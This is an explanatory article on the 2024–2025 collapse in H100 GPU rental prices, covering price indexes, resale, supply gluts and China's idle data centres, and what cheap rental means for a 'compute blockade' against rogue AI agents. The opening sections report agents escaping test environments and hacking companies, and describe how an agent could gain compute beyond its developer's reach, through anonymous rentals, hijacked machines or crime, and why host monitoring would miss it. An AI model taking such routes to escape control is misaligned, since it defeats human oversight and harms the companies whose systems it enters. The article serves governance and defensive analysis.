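# The collapse of GPU rental prices after 2024 and its effect on denying compute to rogue AI agents

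## What is a rented GPU-hour, and how could hosts cut off a rogue AI agent?

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip that does many simple calculations at once. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw video games, but the chips also suit artificial intelligence, because an AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights, and using one mostly means multiplying and adding. GPUs are used both for training, which adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model does its job well, and for inference, which runs the finished model, for example to answer a question or take the next step in a task.

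The H100, which Nvidia released in March 2023, became the standard chip for this work. It is still the usual benchmark for rental prices, although Nvidia has since released the H200 and then the Blackwell generation (the B200, B300, GB200 and GB300). Eugene Cheah, in *$2 H100s*, a 2024 account of the rental market, recalls that the H100 was pitched as having three times the power of the previous chip, the A100, for twice the price. He puts the cost of installing and running one H100 in a data centre at $50,000 or more, before electricity and cooling. H100s come eight to a server. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy*, price such a server at roughly $250,000, and the usual buyer connects many of them into a cluster of 256 to 2,048 GPUs. The rental market exists because few people who want to use H100s can spend that much.

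A GPU-hour is the use of one GPU for one hour. Hosts, the businesses or people that rent out GPUs, charge by the GPU-hour, so a customer who rents an eight-GPU server for a day pays for 192 GPU-hours. If a GPU goes unrented for an hour, the host cannot sell that hour later but must still pay the loan on the machine and most of its other costs. Hosts therefore closely watch their utilisation, the share of available GPU-hours that they rent out.

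### On-demand, spot and contract

The on-demand price is the posted price for renting with no commitment. The spot price is the price of spare capacity. It changes with demand, and the host often keeps the right to take the machine back. The contract price is the price a host and a customer negotiate for a fixed term, often a year or more.

According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), a host typically cuts its on-demand price only when too many machines are idle and raises it only when all are in use. The price therefore stays flat for long stretches and then jumps, so utilisation shows changes in demand earlier. Contract prices follow the market more closely, but hosts and customers negotiate them privately and seldom publish them.

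Most of the money in GPU rental comes from long-term contracts. Large hosts prefer terms of at least a year. In the largest deals, AI laboratories sign for four or five years and take clusters of 50 megawatts or more, which SemiAnalysis equates to about 24,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Hosts like these deals partly because they can borrow against them. They often offer only their leftover capacity for on-demand and spot rental, though some companies, such as Runpod and Lambda, have built a good business on it.

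A host also learns more about customers who sign for a year, because they have normally negotiated with a sales team. Someone renting one server for an afternoon may only have filled in a web form and supplied a means of payment.

### From the chip maker to the final user

Cheah divides the H100 trade into five layers. Server makers working with Nvidia make a one-time sale of the hardware to data-centre companies, which house it and sell long reservations. Their customers include venture-capital funds, large companies and start-ups that planned to train their own models. Resellers, including Runpod, SF Compute, Together.ai and Vast.ai, offer the capacity that those customers are not using. The fifth layer is firms that rent GPUs from any of the others, load models onto them and sell access to the models. Cheah's own company, Featherless.AI, is one of these firms, so he gains when GPUs are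 cheap.

The resale layer grew out of the 2023 scramble for GPUs. Data-centre companies pressed customers to commit for three to five years at more than $4 per GPU-hour, typically with half or all of the money up front. Some customers finished training their model and no longer needed the cluster. Others gave up on training and instead adapted a model that someone else had released for free, which usually takes a single server. Both groups were left with machines they had already paid for, often 8 to 64 servers. Cheah observes that such owners would rather undercut the market than hold out for a better price and risk renting out nothing.

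Patel and Nishball sort the hosts by type of company. Hyperscalers are the largest general cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Neoclouds mainly rent out GPUs. In late 2024 they ranged from four giants, of which CoreWeave was by far the largest, to a couple of dozen newcomers, most of which had fewer than 10,000 GPUs or none running yet. Brokers and marketplaces own no GPUs. A marketplace lets many hosts or resellers offer GPUs to renters on one platform.

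The company that owns a chip often doesn't deal directly with its final user. Suppose a start-up reserves sixty servers from a data-centre company and lists twenty of them on a marketplace. The data-centre company knows the start-up. The marketplace holds the account and payment details of whoever rents the twenty servers, and the start-up may know only that they are bringing in money. If that renter turns out to be dangerous, the company that can shut down the servers is two contracts away from the one that has the renter's name. Even during the shortage of early 2026, SemiAnalysis heard of renters dividing up their clusters and subletting the pieces.

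### Why a rogue AI agent might need to rent

A rogue AI agent is an AI system that acts on its own, outside the control of its developer or operator. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) adds that it pursues its own goals, which may or may not be harmful. Mild cases already exist. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN 79* reports that Anthropic's agents had also hacked into companies from supposedly secure internal systems.

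Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose* points out a weakness of the OpenAI agents, which is that their weights never left OpenAI's own machines. The agents did not copy themselves or look for other computers to run on, and as a last resort somebody could have unplugged the right server. To survive a shutdown like that, an agent needs computing power that its developer does not control.

A rogue agent could get compute by opening an account with a company that runs models for customers. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes this as the default way to deploy a capable agent, for criminals and everyone else, because it is easy and gives access to the strongest models. But every step the agent takes then goes through the vendor and leaves a record on an account the vendor can close. An agent with its own copy of a model's weights escapes that control if it can find GPUs to run them on. It might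 hijack other people's machines or persuade somebody to buy hardware for it, but renting is simpler because it takes only an account and money.

Money may not be much of an obstacle for rogue agents. Hyperdimensional expects them to earn it through online piecework or crime. Cryptocurrency would let them hold it without a bank, and *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* notes that tests of whether a model could replicate itself have for some time included whether it can set up a Bitcoin wallet. Still, agents would have to keep paying for compute. Ordinary software costs almost nothing to copy and run, whereas each working copy of a large model ties up expensive chips for as long as it runs. Hyperdimensional regards this as the only built-in limit on how far agents could multiply, and a blockade would try to tighten it.

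### What a compute blockade asks of hosts

A compute blockade is a coordinated refusal by hosts to supply computing power to rogue AI agents. Each host has to identify its customers, turn away the suspect ones, detect when an accepted customer is misusing machines, and shut those machines off. Vetting covers all the checks on who a customer is and what the customer is doing. The identity check is called a know-your-customer check, a practice from banking. The hosts have to act together because, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out, a customer refused by one provider can spread the work over several others, or over several countries.

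Hyperdimensional proposes forbidding anonymous access to large amounts of cloud computing and blacklisting agents that commit crimes. But it argues that banning every self-supporting agent would push the law-abiding ones into crime too. Denying compute only to rogue agents would avoid that objection, but only if hosts can tell which agents are rogue.

The idea of hosts as gatekeepers came from a gap in US export controls. The United States had restricted the sale of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese customer could still rent the same chips over the internet. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government require hosts to verify their largest customers. A host would collect proof of incorporation, the names of directors and owners, and a broad statement of what the computing was for. Where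 relevant, it would also check anyone the customer sublet to. They saw an advantage over export controls because a host can end a rental at any moment, while nobody can recall a chip after it has shipped.

Egan and Heim drew on banking for warnings as well as for their model. American banks largely ignored their duty to report large cash transactions from 1972 until 1985, when regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000. Reporting then rose sharply, but more customers evaded it by splitting their deposits to stay under the $10,000 threshold. Egan and Heim expected customers to split computing orders among hosts in the same way. They wanted hosts to share information about customers who did this, though American competition law might prevent it.

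*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) expanded the hosts' job to four roles. As securers, hosts protect models from theft. As record keepers, they preserve records of who used how much computing, which investigators can consult after an incident. As verifiers, they check customers' identities and test whether customers are doing what they claim. As enforcers, they restrict or end access. The paper's list of targets for enforcement includes an AI system that behaves like a computer worm, a program that spreads by copying itself from machine to machine.

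Heim and colleagues rate cutting off an account as highly feasible, and hosts do it all the time, but noticing misuse is much harder. A host knows which chips a customer is using and for how many hours, and can probably recognise a large training run from that. It does not normally see the customer's code or files, and many customers choose a host for that reason. Without looking inside, it cannot identify and stop a particular model. Even watching for unusually heavy inference may not work, according to *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026), because dangerous use may not be heavy enough to stand out. An agent running a model on a rented server would probably look much like a start-up running a chatbot. Hosts therefore have to rely mostly on checking customers' identities before renting to them.

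### Gatekeepers for large customers

Both proposals targeted large training runs. Egan and Heim suggested starting the checks at about the amount of computing used to train GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, with warnings when a customer reached 50% and 80% of that amount. They set inference aside, and they expected most customers to fall either far below the threshold or well above it. Heim and colleagues also meant to leave individuals and small firms alone. Later work has mostly followed this pattern. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), for example, reserves its checks for users above a set threshold. In the United States, the rules are unsettled even for large customers. The Trump and Biden administrations both proposed know-your-customer rules for cloud companies, and *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, in Issues in Science and Technology, still calls for them.

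A rogue agent may need very little compute by comparison. In 2024, according to Cheah, people typically ran a 405-billion-parameter open model, one in GPT-4's class, on a single H100 server. The biggest models of 2026 run best on larger systems, such as one that links 72 GB300 chips, but these are still far smaller than a training cluster. Egan and Heim cite an estimate of $50 million for training GPT-4. At $2 per GPU-hour, that buys 25 million GPU-hours, enough to run one eight-GPU server for more than 350 years. The conversion is crude, since GPT-4's developers paid different prices for different chips, but even if it is off by a factor of ten, the agent would not come near the threshold.

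In a footnote, Egan and Heim imagine a worm-like AI model seeking more computing power to copy itself, and say that hosts should make sure their customers are legitimate legal entities. They also mention that hosts could run light checks on every customer and thorough ones on the largest. An agent renting one or two servers would face only the light checks.

Their argument for practicality also relies on the market conditions of 2023. GPUs were scarce, so anyone who wanted thousands of them had to ask in advance, and an order worth tens of millions of dollars went through a sales team. The host would know about such a customer anyway. Hosts never had that advantage with small renters, and in a glut (a period when many rentable GPUs sit idle at current prices), even large customers may not have to queue.

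A glut of GPUs may make hosts less likely to turn away rogue agents, because a host with idle machines gives up income whenever it refuses a customer. Low prices also let an agent rent more with whatever money it has. A shortage should have the opposite effect, since a host with a waiting list can be selective. But a shortage also makes subletting profitable, and every sublet adds another contract between the machine's owner and the person or agent using it.

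## How far did H100 rental prices fall?

The often-quoted 75% fall in H100 rental prices, from $8 an hour in 2023 to $2 in late 2024, compares two different kinds of price. Cheah's essay opens with this comparison, giving a price of $8 "if you could get them" a year earlier and less than $2 on seven resale markets when he wrote. Founders in a hurry paid $8 at the worst point of the shortage. The $2 price was mostly for capacity that somebody else had already paid for and no longer wanted. Measuring how far prices really fell requires following one kind of price over time.

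### From launch to October 2025

According to Cheah, hosts charged about $4.70 per GPU-hour when the H100 reached the rental market in 2023, and demand soon pushed the price above $8. The buyers were start-ups rushing to train a model that would convince investors to fund their next round. For most of that year, customers who wanted to pay less than $4.70 had to pay a large sum in advance. At the start of 2024, several hosts were charging about $2.85, or 39% below the launch price. In August 2024, a renter could get a few GPUs for days or weeks at $1 to $2 per GPU-hour by bidding at auction. Cheah put the decline at 40% a year or more, especially for small clusters. Nvidia had projected $4 per GPU-hour across four years in its marketing, but the market price fell below that in under 18 months.

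Cheah's figures up to early 2024 are the prices hosts charged, but his August figure is an auction price for small slices of time. The last drop in his series therefore combines a fall in the market with a move to a cheaper kind of rental.

The research firm SemiAnalysis has tracked rental prices by length of contract since 2023. The price history published with SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* makes it possible to keep the different kinds of price apart. These are some of its figures, in dollars per GPU-hour:

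| Period | Composite index | On-demand | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | n/a | n/a | 2.70–3.40 |
| Second half of 2023 | 6.62 | n/a | 2.65–3.30 |
| January–March 2024 | 5.78 | n/a | 2.50–3.10 |
| April–June 2024 | 4.77 | 3.90 | 2.20–2.50 |
| July–September 2024 | 4.44 | 3.45 | 2.15–2.45 |
| October–December 2024 | 3.91 | 2.85–3.15 | 1.90–2.10 |
| April–June 2025 | 3.34 | 2.50–3.00 | 1.80–2.10 |
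| July 2025 | 2.79 | 2.25–3.00 | 1.70–2.00 |
| October 2025 | 2.84 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.45–1.95 |

The ranges cover the middle half of the prices SemiAnalysis found. The one-year prices are based on the customer paying 25% in advance. SemiAnalysis puts the low for one-year contracts at $1.70 in October 2025, the middle of that month's range. Prices then began to rise.

One-year contracts never came near $8. In the second half of 2023, a typical one-year customer paid about $3, while the composite index averaged $6.62. The usual account says prices fell to $2 by late 2024, which fits one-year contracts. On-demand machines still cost about $3 then, even though Patel and Nishball had noted "meaningful declines" in on-demand prices within a single month that autumn.

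Cheah's figure of more than $4 for long contracts in 2023 is hard to reconcile with SemiAnalysis' $2.65 to $3.30 for one-year contracts, because longer contracts normally have lower hourly prices. Cheah may have been describing the customers in the weakest position, such as the image-generation start-ups that he says paid extra to get to the front of the queue for a new cluster. SemiAnalysis has the broader sample, and it also found in early 2026 that some customers were renewing H100 contracts at exactly the rate they had signed two or three years before. New one-year contracts then cost between $2 and $2.70, so those renewals fit an old rate under $3 better than one above $4.

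### How the indexes are built

GPU-hours have no central exchange, so nobody has a complete record of what people pay. Publishers of price indexes survey people in the market, collect posted prices, gather records of completed rentals, or combine these methods.

SemiAnalysis gets its one-year price from a monthly survey of more than 100 hosts, buyers and sellers, and checks the answers against transaction data and deals it arranges. A survey has the advantage of covering private contracts, where most of the volume trades. But outsiders can't check the answers, and SemiAnalysis also helps AI laboratories find GPUs, so it is not a detached observer. A monthly range also reveals little about a price spike that lasts a week.

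Posted prices are much easier to collect, since anyone can read them on a website, but customers may not be paying them. Large customers negotiate, and SemiAnalysis finds that hosts often change their posted prices only after contract prices have moved. Some hosts hardly change them at all. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, puts Google's mid-2023 list price for a machine with eight H100s at about $88 an hour, or $11 per GPU. In July 2026 IntuitionLabs still had it at $88.49, despite the crash in between.

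An average of posted prices can also move when no host changes its price, because the mix of listings varies from month to month. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) tracks 17 GPU models at 75 providers and takes the median of the prices on offer each month. For the newest group of chips, which includes Nvidia's B200 and B300, the on-demand median rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. But the B200 and B300 belong to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which was only beginning to reach customers in October 2024, so the early median must come largely from other chips, probably AMD's MI300X. Much of the apparent rise may come from more expensive chips entering the group. The index groups the H100 with the older A100, the cheaper L40S and other chips. That group's median was $1.35 in October 2024, less than half of what SemiAnalysis found for an on-demand H100, so it is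 a poor guide to the price of the H100 alone.

In May 2025, Silicon Data launched what it called the first daily index of GPU rental prices, using 3.5 million price records from a variety of rental platforms (Silicon Data, 2025). The index adjusts for the H100 version, the machine's location and each platform's terms to make different offers comparable. This should make it steadier than a plain median of listings, although the result depends on how well the company has estimated each adjustment.

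Silicon Data's H100 index fell 23%, from $3.06 in September 2024 to $2.36 in June 2025, according to company figures quoted in *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (Crosley, 2025). The index did not exist until May 2025, so the company must have calculated the 2024 value from older data. According to AI CERTs, a certification company, Silicon Data changed its method on December 3, 2025 and restated its past values. Crosley took the figures from a September 2025 post, so the current index may have different values for the same months.

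Ornn, a competitor of Silicon Data, bases its index on completed rentals. Such an index leaves out prices that nobody pays, but it covers only the rentals its publisher can see, and a few large deals can dominate it if the publisher weights by volume. *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*, an anonymous reference guide, describes a Bloomberg chart from late May 2026 that compared the two companies' H100 indexes. Silicon Data's line was steady, with a modest rise. The guide calls the difference from Ornn's line "stark" and attributes it to method.

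SemiAnalysis' composite index is an hourly average of at most one price per provider, with hyperscalers weighted more heavily than neoclouds and marketplaces. For the H100, it also includes data from the contract survey. If a source fails to report, the index reuses its last price for a limited time, and it excludes any price that jumps implausibly far in one step. SemiAnalysis designed the index so that adding or dropping a source should not move the result. It also favors sources whose prices change, which presumably keeps out list prices like Google's.

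Until mid-2025 the composite was well above the on-demand range, probably because it gives extra weight to hyperscalers. SemiAnalysis explains that they charge more than neoclouds because they mainly serve large companies. The composite then dropped from $3.34 in the second quarter of 2025 to $2.79 in July, while the middle of the one-year range fell by only ten cents. Crosley reports that Amazon cut its H100 prices by about 44% in June. The timing suggests that Amazon's cut caused a good part of the composite's drop, but SemiAnalysis does not publish the list of sources needed to confirm this.

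The older values in the composite may not include contracts at all. SemiAnalysis labelled the same column a "spot" index in an earlier version of the price history. The index also fell slightly from October 2025 to March 2026, from $2.84 to $2.80, while the price of a one-year contract rose by 38%, from $1.70 to $2.35. Silicon Data's index did show some of this upturn. According to the anonymous guide, Silicon Data's H100 price rose 10% between December and January, while SemiAnalysis' index moved by one cent.

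### Different prices for the same chip

H100 rental prices differ depending on whether they are measured by completed rentals or advertised rates. On October 16, 2026, an index of completed H100 rentals at neoclouds stood at $2.74 an hour. The median advertised on-demand price for that week was $3.53, 29% higher, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The advertised figure was provisional and based on 36 listings at 34 providers.

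EconoTimes warns against comparing the two amounts directly, because they cover different rentals and different periods. The transaction index gives more weight to higher-volume rentals, and big customers usually get lower prices. A median of listings is not weighted by volume, so a small host with a high asking price and no customers counts as much as a busy one. An analyst who compared an advertised price at the start of a period with a transaction price at the end could find a 22% fall even if the market had not changed.

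The gap is much wider at the hyperscalers. *SPOTLIGHT* (Lai, An et al., 2026), a paper on cheaper ways to train an image generator, uses the rates that Amazon, Google and Microsoft listed on June 9, 2026 to derive hourly prices of $10.08 for a GPU that the provider can't reclaim and $2.87 for a spot GPU. The paper calls the more expensive GPUs "reserved", but $10.08 is best read as an on-demand price rather than a long-term contract price, because it is close to Google's on-demand list price and far above any contract price that SemiAnalysis recorded.

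The 72% spot discount comes with drawbacks. A host that wants a spot machine back gives only 30 to 120 seconds' warning. Spot GPUs also tend to be scattered over many servers with slow connections between them, which makes them awkward for jobs that need many chips to work closely together. Lai and colleagues had to build special software to cope with both problems. Customers who can't tolerate interruptions would not see a spot GPU at $2.87 as a cheaper version of the same product.

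Networking also affects the price. According to Cheah, the host Voltage Park charged more in 2024 for H100s connected by InfiniBand, a fast network for large training jobs, than for H100s on ordinary Ethernet. Ethernet is slower but works well for inference. Cheah expected big clusters to keep selling at $2.90 or more because the few customers who needed them had no alternative.

So $10.08 was a real list price in mid-2026, higher than the 2023 peak. This casts doubt on some price tables in circulation. Crosley's table for December 2025 has Amazon, Google and Microsoft charging $3.25 to $3.50 on demand. Prices rose over the next six months, but nothing else in the market suggests that they tripled. The tables more likely describe different machines or discounts.

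The $8 figure was also copied from site to site. Crosley and IntuitionLabs both say prices fell from $8 to between $2.85 and $3.50, and both took those numbers from Thunder Compute, a GPU rental company. Crosley also dates the peak to late 2024, which is about a year too late, since SemiAnalysis' composite was already down to $3.91 by then. Still, $8 is a believable peak. The composite averaged $6.62 over the second half of 2023, so plenty of rentals could have been at $8.

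### Comparing like with like

The fall looks different when each price is compared only with an earlier price of the same kind. Where SemiAnalysis gives a range, this table uses the midpoint.

| Kind of price | Start | End | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The usual account | $8 (2023 peak) | $2 (late 2024) | 75% |
| SemiAnalysis composite | $6.62 (second half of 2023) | $2.84 (October 2025) | 57% |
| SemiAnalysis one-year contract | $3.05 (first half of 2023) | $1.70 (October 2025) | 44% |
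| SemiAnalysis on-demand | $3.90 (April–June 2024) | $2.60 (October 2025) | 33% |
| Cheah, contracts of three to five years | over $4 (2023) | about $2.85 (late 2024) | about 30% |
| Silicon Data index | $3.06 (September 2024) | $2.36 (June 2025) | 23% |

Some of these falls are smaller only because the series starts later. The on-demand figures, for example, begin in the spring of 2024, after the worst of the shortage. A period that several series share allows a fairer comparison. Between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2025, SemiAnalysis' composite fell by 25%, its on-demand price by 20% and its one-year price by 15%. Silicon Data's 23% fall covers nearly the same months. The measures differ much more in price level than in rate of decline, with prices ranging from about $1.95 for a one-year contract to $3.34 on the composite.

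The usual account is least accurate for late 2024, the period it describes. By then the composite had fallen 41% from its 2023 level and one-year contracts had fallen 34%. Cheah's essay is a main source of the "$8 to $2" story, but his own figures for long contracts show a fall of about 30%. A fair estimate for late 2024 is therefore a fall of 30% to 40%. By October 2025 prices had fallen by roughly half, somewhat less for contracts and somewhat more on the composite.

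The usual account is closest to the truth for short rentals. Customers with contracts had never paid $8 an hour, so their prices had less far to fall. Someone who rented for a few hours at $8 an hour at the peak, then rented again on demand in October 2025 at about $2.60, would have saved 67%. In a resale auction, the saving could have passed 75% as early as August 2024. It is hard to tell how typical these cases were, because SemiAnalysis has no separate on-demand price for 2023 and the $8 figure is based mainly on recollection.

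A rogue agent would probably also want short rentals. The $1.70 price was for customers who committed to a year. For one eight-GPU server, that comes to about $119,000, with almost $30,000 due in advance, and the customer usually has to negotiate with the host's sales team. The same server on demand cost about $21 an hour in October 2025, down from $64 an hour at the 2023 peak, and the renter could end the rental at any time.

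## Why did supply outrun demand in 2024 and 2025?

H100 rental prices fell mainly because chips that companies had ordered during the 2023 shortage arrived after many of those companies had stopped needing them. Total demand for GPUs seems to have kept growing, but fewer small and medium-sized firms were training their own models, and those firms had been the usual customers for clusters of a few hundred GPUs.

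### Late deliveries and resale

In 2023, a company could wait 8 to 11 months for an order of H100s. By early 2024 the wait had fallen to three or four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Buyers of Nvidia's highest-end H100 AI GPU are reportedly reselling them*. Later that year, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's H100 AI GPU shortages ease as lead times drop* (2024) put it at 8 to 12 weeks.

In Latent Space's interview *SF Compute* (2025), Evan Conrad, who runs the GPU marketplace SF Compute, says that many delayed clusters came online together once suppliers had cleared their bottlenecks. Besides GPUs, a cluster needs network cables, network cards, generators and a building, and a shortage of any of these could delay it. Conrad says some buyers had also ordered more than they needed so that they would get enough.

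Shipment figures fit this account. The research firm Omdia estimated that Nvidia's 12 largest customers received over two million Hopper chips (the H100's generation) in 2024, more than three times as many as in 2023. The estimate comes from a press report copied in a forum post, *Some stats on AMD vs NVDA AI processors*. The evidence for a surge in supply is strong, but it doesn't show how much of that supply reached the rental market, since several of those customers bought chips for their own use.

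Some of the chips that reached the rental market came from buyers who had changed their minds. Waits peaked at six months or more, so Cheah thinks many start-ups had paid for their machines before deciding not to train a model. SF Compute also began with unwanted capacity. Its founders planned to train an audio model and needed a cluster for one month, but every host they asked wanted a commitment of at least a year. They signed for a year and sublet the other eleven months. The cluster cost about $500,000 every 30 days, roughly all the money they had.

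Resale moves idle GPUs from long contracts to the short-term market without adding to the world's stock. This helps explain why short-term rental prices fell further than contract prices. Conrad also saw hosts that had built clusters before signing customers. In Village Global's *Evan Conrad on the AI Compute Bubble*, he recalls such hosts selling H100 time on his marketplace for 40 cents an hour.

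Cheah, Conrad and the early 2024 press reports all describe resale, so there is little doubt that it happened. Nobody seems to have counted how many GPUs came back to the market this way.

### Fewer firms trained their own models

By 2024, some open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were good enough that many firms adapted one instead of training their own. According to Cheah, adapting a model seldom takes more than four H100 servers, while training even a fairly small one from scratch takes 16 or more. A firm that switched therefore usually needed at least 75% fewer servers.

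Cheah estimates that fewer than 20 teams worldwide were building large models and fewer than 30 were building smaller ones. By this count, fewer than 50 teams could have wanted 16 or more H100 servers for training at any one time, while more than 50 clusters of that size existed.

Cheah gives no method for this estimate, and the argument suits his business, which sells access to open-weight models. The surplus may have been smaller than he suggests, because a large team could fill several clusters and a cluster can run models as well as train them. It could also have been larger, because "more than 50" may be far too low. Patel and Nishball were tracking nearly 30 neoclouds, whose usual clusters had 32 servers or more. The estimate is better evidence that one well-placed supplier saw too few customers than of how large the surplus was.

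Running open-weight models did not create enough demand to use the extra GPUs. OpenRouter is a service that passes requests to many companies' models. Conrad estimated that about ten H100 servers could handle all of its traffic except requests to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models. OpenRouter is only one service, but Conrad believed that a few large companies had nearly all the demand for inference.

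Conrad said in the spring of 2025 that demand for GPUs was higher than ever, but that supply had grown too. This is compatible with Cheah's account, which is about small and medium-sized training clusters. In early 2024, while start-ups were reselling their H100s, OpenAI and other large developers still couldn't get enough. They needed tens of thousands of connected chips, and scattered clusters of 128 or 256 were little use to them. Conrad expected a shortage to return by the winter because new models do more computing per answer, and contract prices began to rise after October 2025.

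### Large developers and cheaper chips

Cheah also blames the largest developers, such as Meta and xAI, for leaving the rental market to build their own data centres. Omdia estimates that in 2024 Meta bought 224,000 Hopper chips (Fortune, 2024) and xAI and Tesla bought about 200,000 (Data Center Dynamics).

But large companies kept renting. Microsoft bought 485,000 Hopper chips that year, more than any other company, and Patel and Nishball found that it was still spending about $200 million a month at neoclouds. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, that would pay for about 110,000 GPUs running continuously. Large developers probably did abandon clusters that had become too small for their models, but the evidence that they reduced total rental demand is weak.

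It is also hard to show that cheaper chips took much work from the H100. According to Cheah, Nvidia's own L40S was better value for inference because it had a third of the H100's performance at a fifth of the price. AMD and Intel sold competing chips, and GPUs once used to mine cryptocurrency could run small models. However, AMD's largest sales were to companies whose supply of GPUs didn't depend on cheap rentals. According to Omdia, Meta bought 173,000 AMD chips, and AMD supplied one in six of the 581,000 GPUs that Microsoft bought.

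Chinese rents are rough evidence that the surplus extended beyond the H100. KrASIA's *Nvidia GPU rentals drop sharply, but experts say no cause for panic* (2024) reports that rents for the RTX 4090, a gaming card that can also run AI models, fell by about 40% in the first ten months of 2024. H100 rents fell by about 50%. If customers had left the H100 for cheaper chips, rents for the cheaper chips should have held up better.

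### Waiting for Blackwell

Nvidia announced Blackwell in March 2024, well before customers could use it. KrASIA quotes an industry insider who said that many AI companies were putting off H100 deals because the Blackwell-based GB200 would do the same work for less. Nvidia had planned to release the GB200 in the third quarter of 2024, but the release slipped to the fourth quarter or early 2025.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, encouraged the idea that the H100 would soon be obsolete. At the company's March 2025 conference, he said that "you couldn't give Hoppers away" once Blackwell shipped in volume. He based this on output per megawatt of electricity. According to Lockwood's *GTC 2025 recap* (2025), a GB200 system could produce 9.2 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) per second per megawatt, against 2 million for Hopper. Huang also had a commercial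 interest in promoting Blackwell. According to Futuriom's *NVIDIA's CEO Talks Up AI Factories* (2025), he told the same audience that the four largest American clouds had already bought 1.8 million Blackwell GPUs that year, after buying 1.3 million Hoppers in all of 2024.

Hopper chips still had buyers after Blackwell arrived. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that Nvidia described its switch to Blackwell as "nearly complete" by April 2025, yet sales of the H100 and H200 rose in the following quarter. The timing of the price fall also counts against Blackwell as the main cause. The price of one-year H100 contracts fell about 29% between the first and last quarters of 2024, when very few customers had Blackwell chips, and only another 15% by October 2025.

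Blackwell probably did not start the fall in H100 rental prices, though it probably made buyers more cautious in 2024 and kept prices low in 2025. Customers waiting for Blackwell would mainly have avoided long H100 contracts and could still have rented H100s by the week, yet prices for short rentals fell further than contract prices.

### China's data centres

China had a glut at the same time, and local governments played a much larger part in it. KrASIA reports that monthly H100 rents fell from between 120,000 and 180,000 yuan in early 2024 to about 75,000 yuan ten months later. These figures make sense only for a server of eight GPUs, although KrASIA describes them as prices per card. On that reading, the price fell from between $2.90 and $4.30 per GPU-hour to about $1.80, slightly less than Americans were paying on one-year contracts. American export controls barred the sale of H100s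 to China, but KrASIA's sources say many arrived through Hong Kong and Singapore.

Much of the building followed China's Eastern Data, Western Computing plan, which aimed to put data centres in western provinces with cheap electricity. Provinces competed for the centres with subsidies, tax breaks and reduced rents, according to The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn’t enough*. A Reuters investigation carried by Malay Mail (2025) found that state spending on the centres recorded in procurement documents rose from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024. A project manager told Reuters that investors built without checking demand because they expected the government and state-owned firms to be the customers.

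Many of the new centres were also hard to use. Some were too far from the eastern cities, and too poorly connected to them, for work that needs a quick response. *Tech war* (Che, 2024) adds that officials quietly told many government-backed projects to favour Chinese chips, which are harder to connect into large clusters and support fewer models.

The best available figures for vacancy are informal. Four sources told Reuters in July 2025 that data centres were using about 20% to 30% of their capacity. TechRadar, citing MIT Technology Review, repeats Chinese press reports that up to 80% of the new capacity was idle. These figures are consistent, but they may come from the same industry talk. Che quotes an official report with a figure below 5%, but it covers ordinary processors in privately held servers, so it is weak evidence about GPUs.

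DeepSeek's R1 model can only have worsened an existing surplus, because rents had already halved by the time the Chinese developer released it in January 2025. An official at China's State Information Centre had warned in April 2024 of a glut, and Data Center Knowledge's *China’s Hectic AI Rollout Has Left Data Centers Idling* cites an even earlier Chinese report of idle servers and closures. Sixth Tone's *Can China’s Unused Data Centers Get a Second Life?* nevertheless blames the idle centres largely on DeepSeek, because R1 performed well at low cost. Of 144 companies that registered to develop large language models in 2024, only about 10% were still investing in large-scale training after R1.

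The Chinese government responded by restricting construction and trying to find customers. In 2025 the state planning agency reviewed the sector, tightened its scrutiny of projects planned after March 20 and banned local governments from taking part in small ones. A source told Reuters that new projects would need a signed customer and a minimum level of use. The government also restated a utilisation target of 60% and ruled out new large centres in cities where utilisation of existing ones was below 50%. Reuters counted over 100 cancelled projects in the 18 months to July 2025, compared with 11 in 2023.

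China's industry ministry worked with the three state telecoms companies on a national cloud service that would sell existing data centres' spare capacity, with standardised connections by 2028. Some local governments gave firms computing vouchers. In November 2025, China began cutting electricity bills by up to half for data centres using Chinese chips.

The idle Chinese centres probably did little to lower H100 prices elsewhere. Many had chips other than H100s, and the network for selling their capacity did not yet exist.

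### Amazon's price cut

In June 2025, Amazon cut its on-demand prices by 44% for the H100, 33% for the A100 and 25% for the H200. AWS's *Announcing up to 45% price reduction for Amazon EC2 NVIDIA GPU-accelerated instances* (2025) says the cuts pass on savings from Amazon's growing scale, but it also describes GPUs as scarce, with demand growing faster than supply.

*Cloud AI price cuts challenge dedicated deployments* (Rogers, 2025) suggests less generous reasons for Amazon's price cuts. Amazon's customers wanted its new Blackwell machines, so it had to make the older ones more attractive. Neoclouds were also charging much less. Amazon had become better at sharing GPUs among its own teams, and its higher sales let it accept a smaller margin on each machine. Rogers doesn't estimate how much each reason mattered, but the first two are consistent with Amazon struggling to rent out its H100s.

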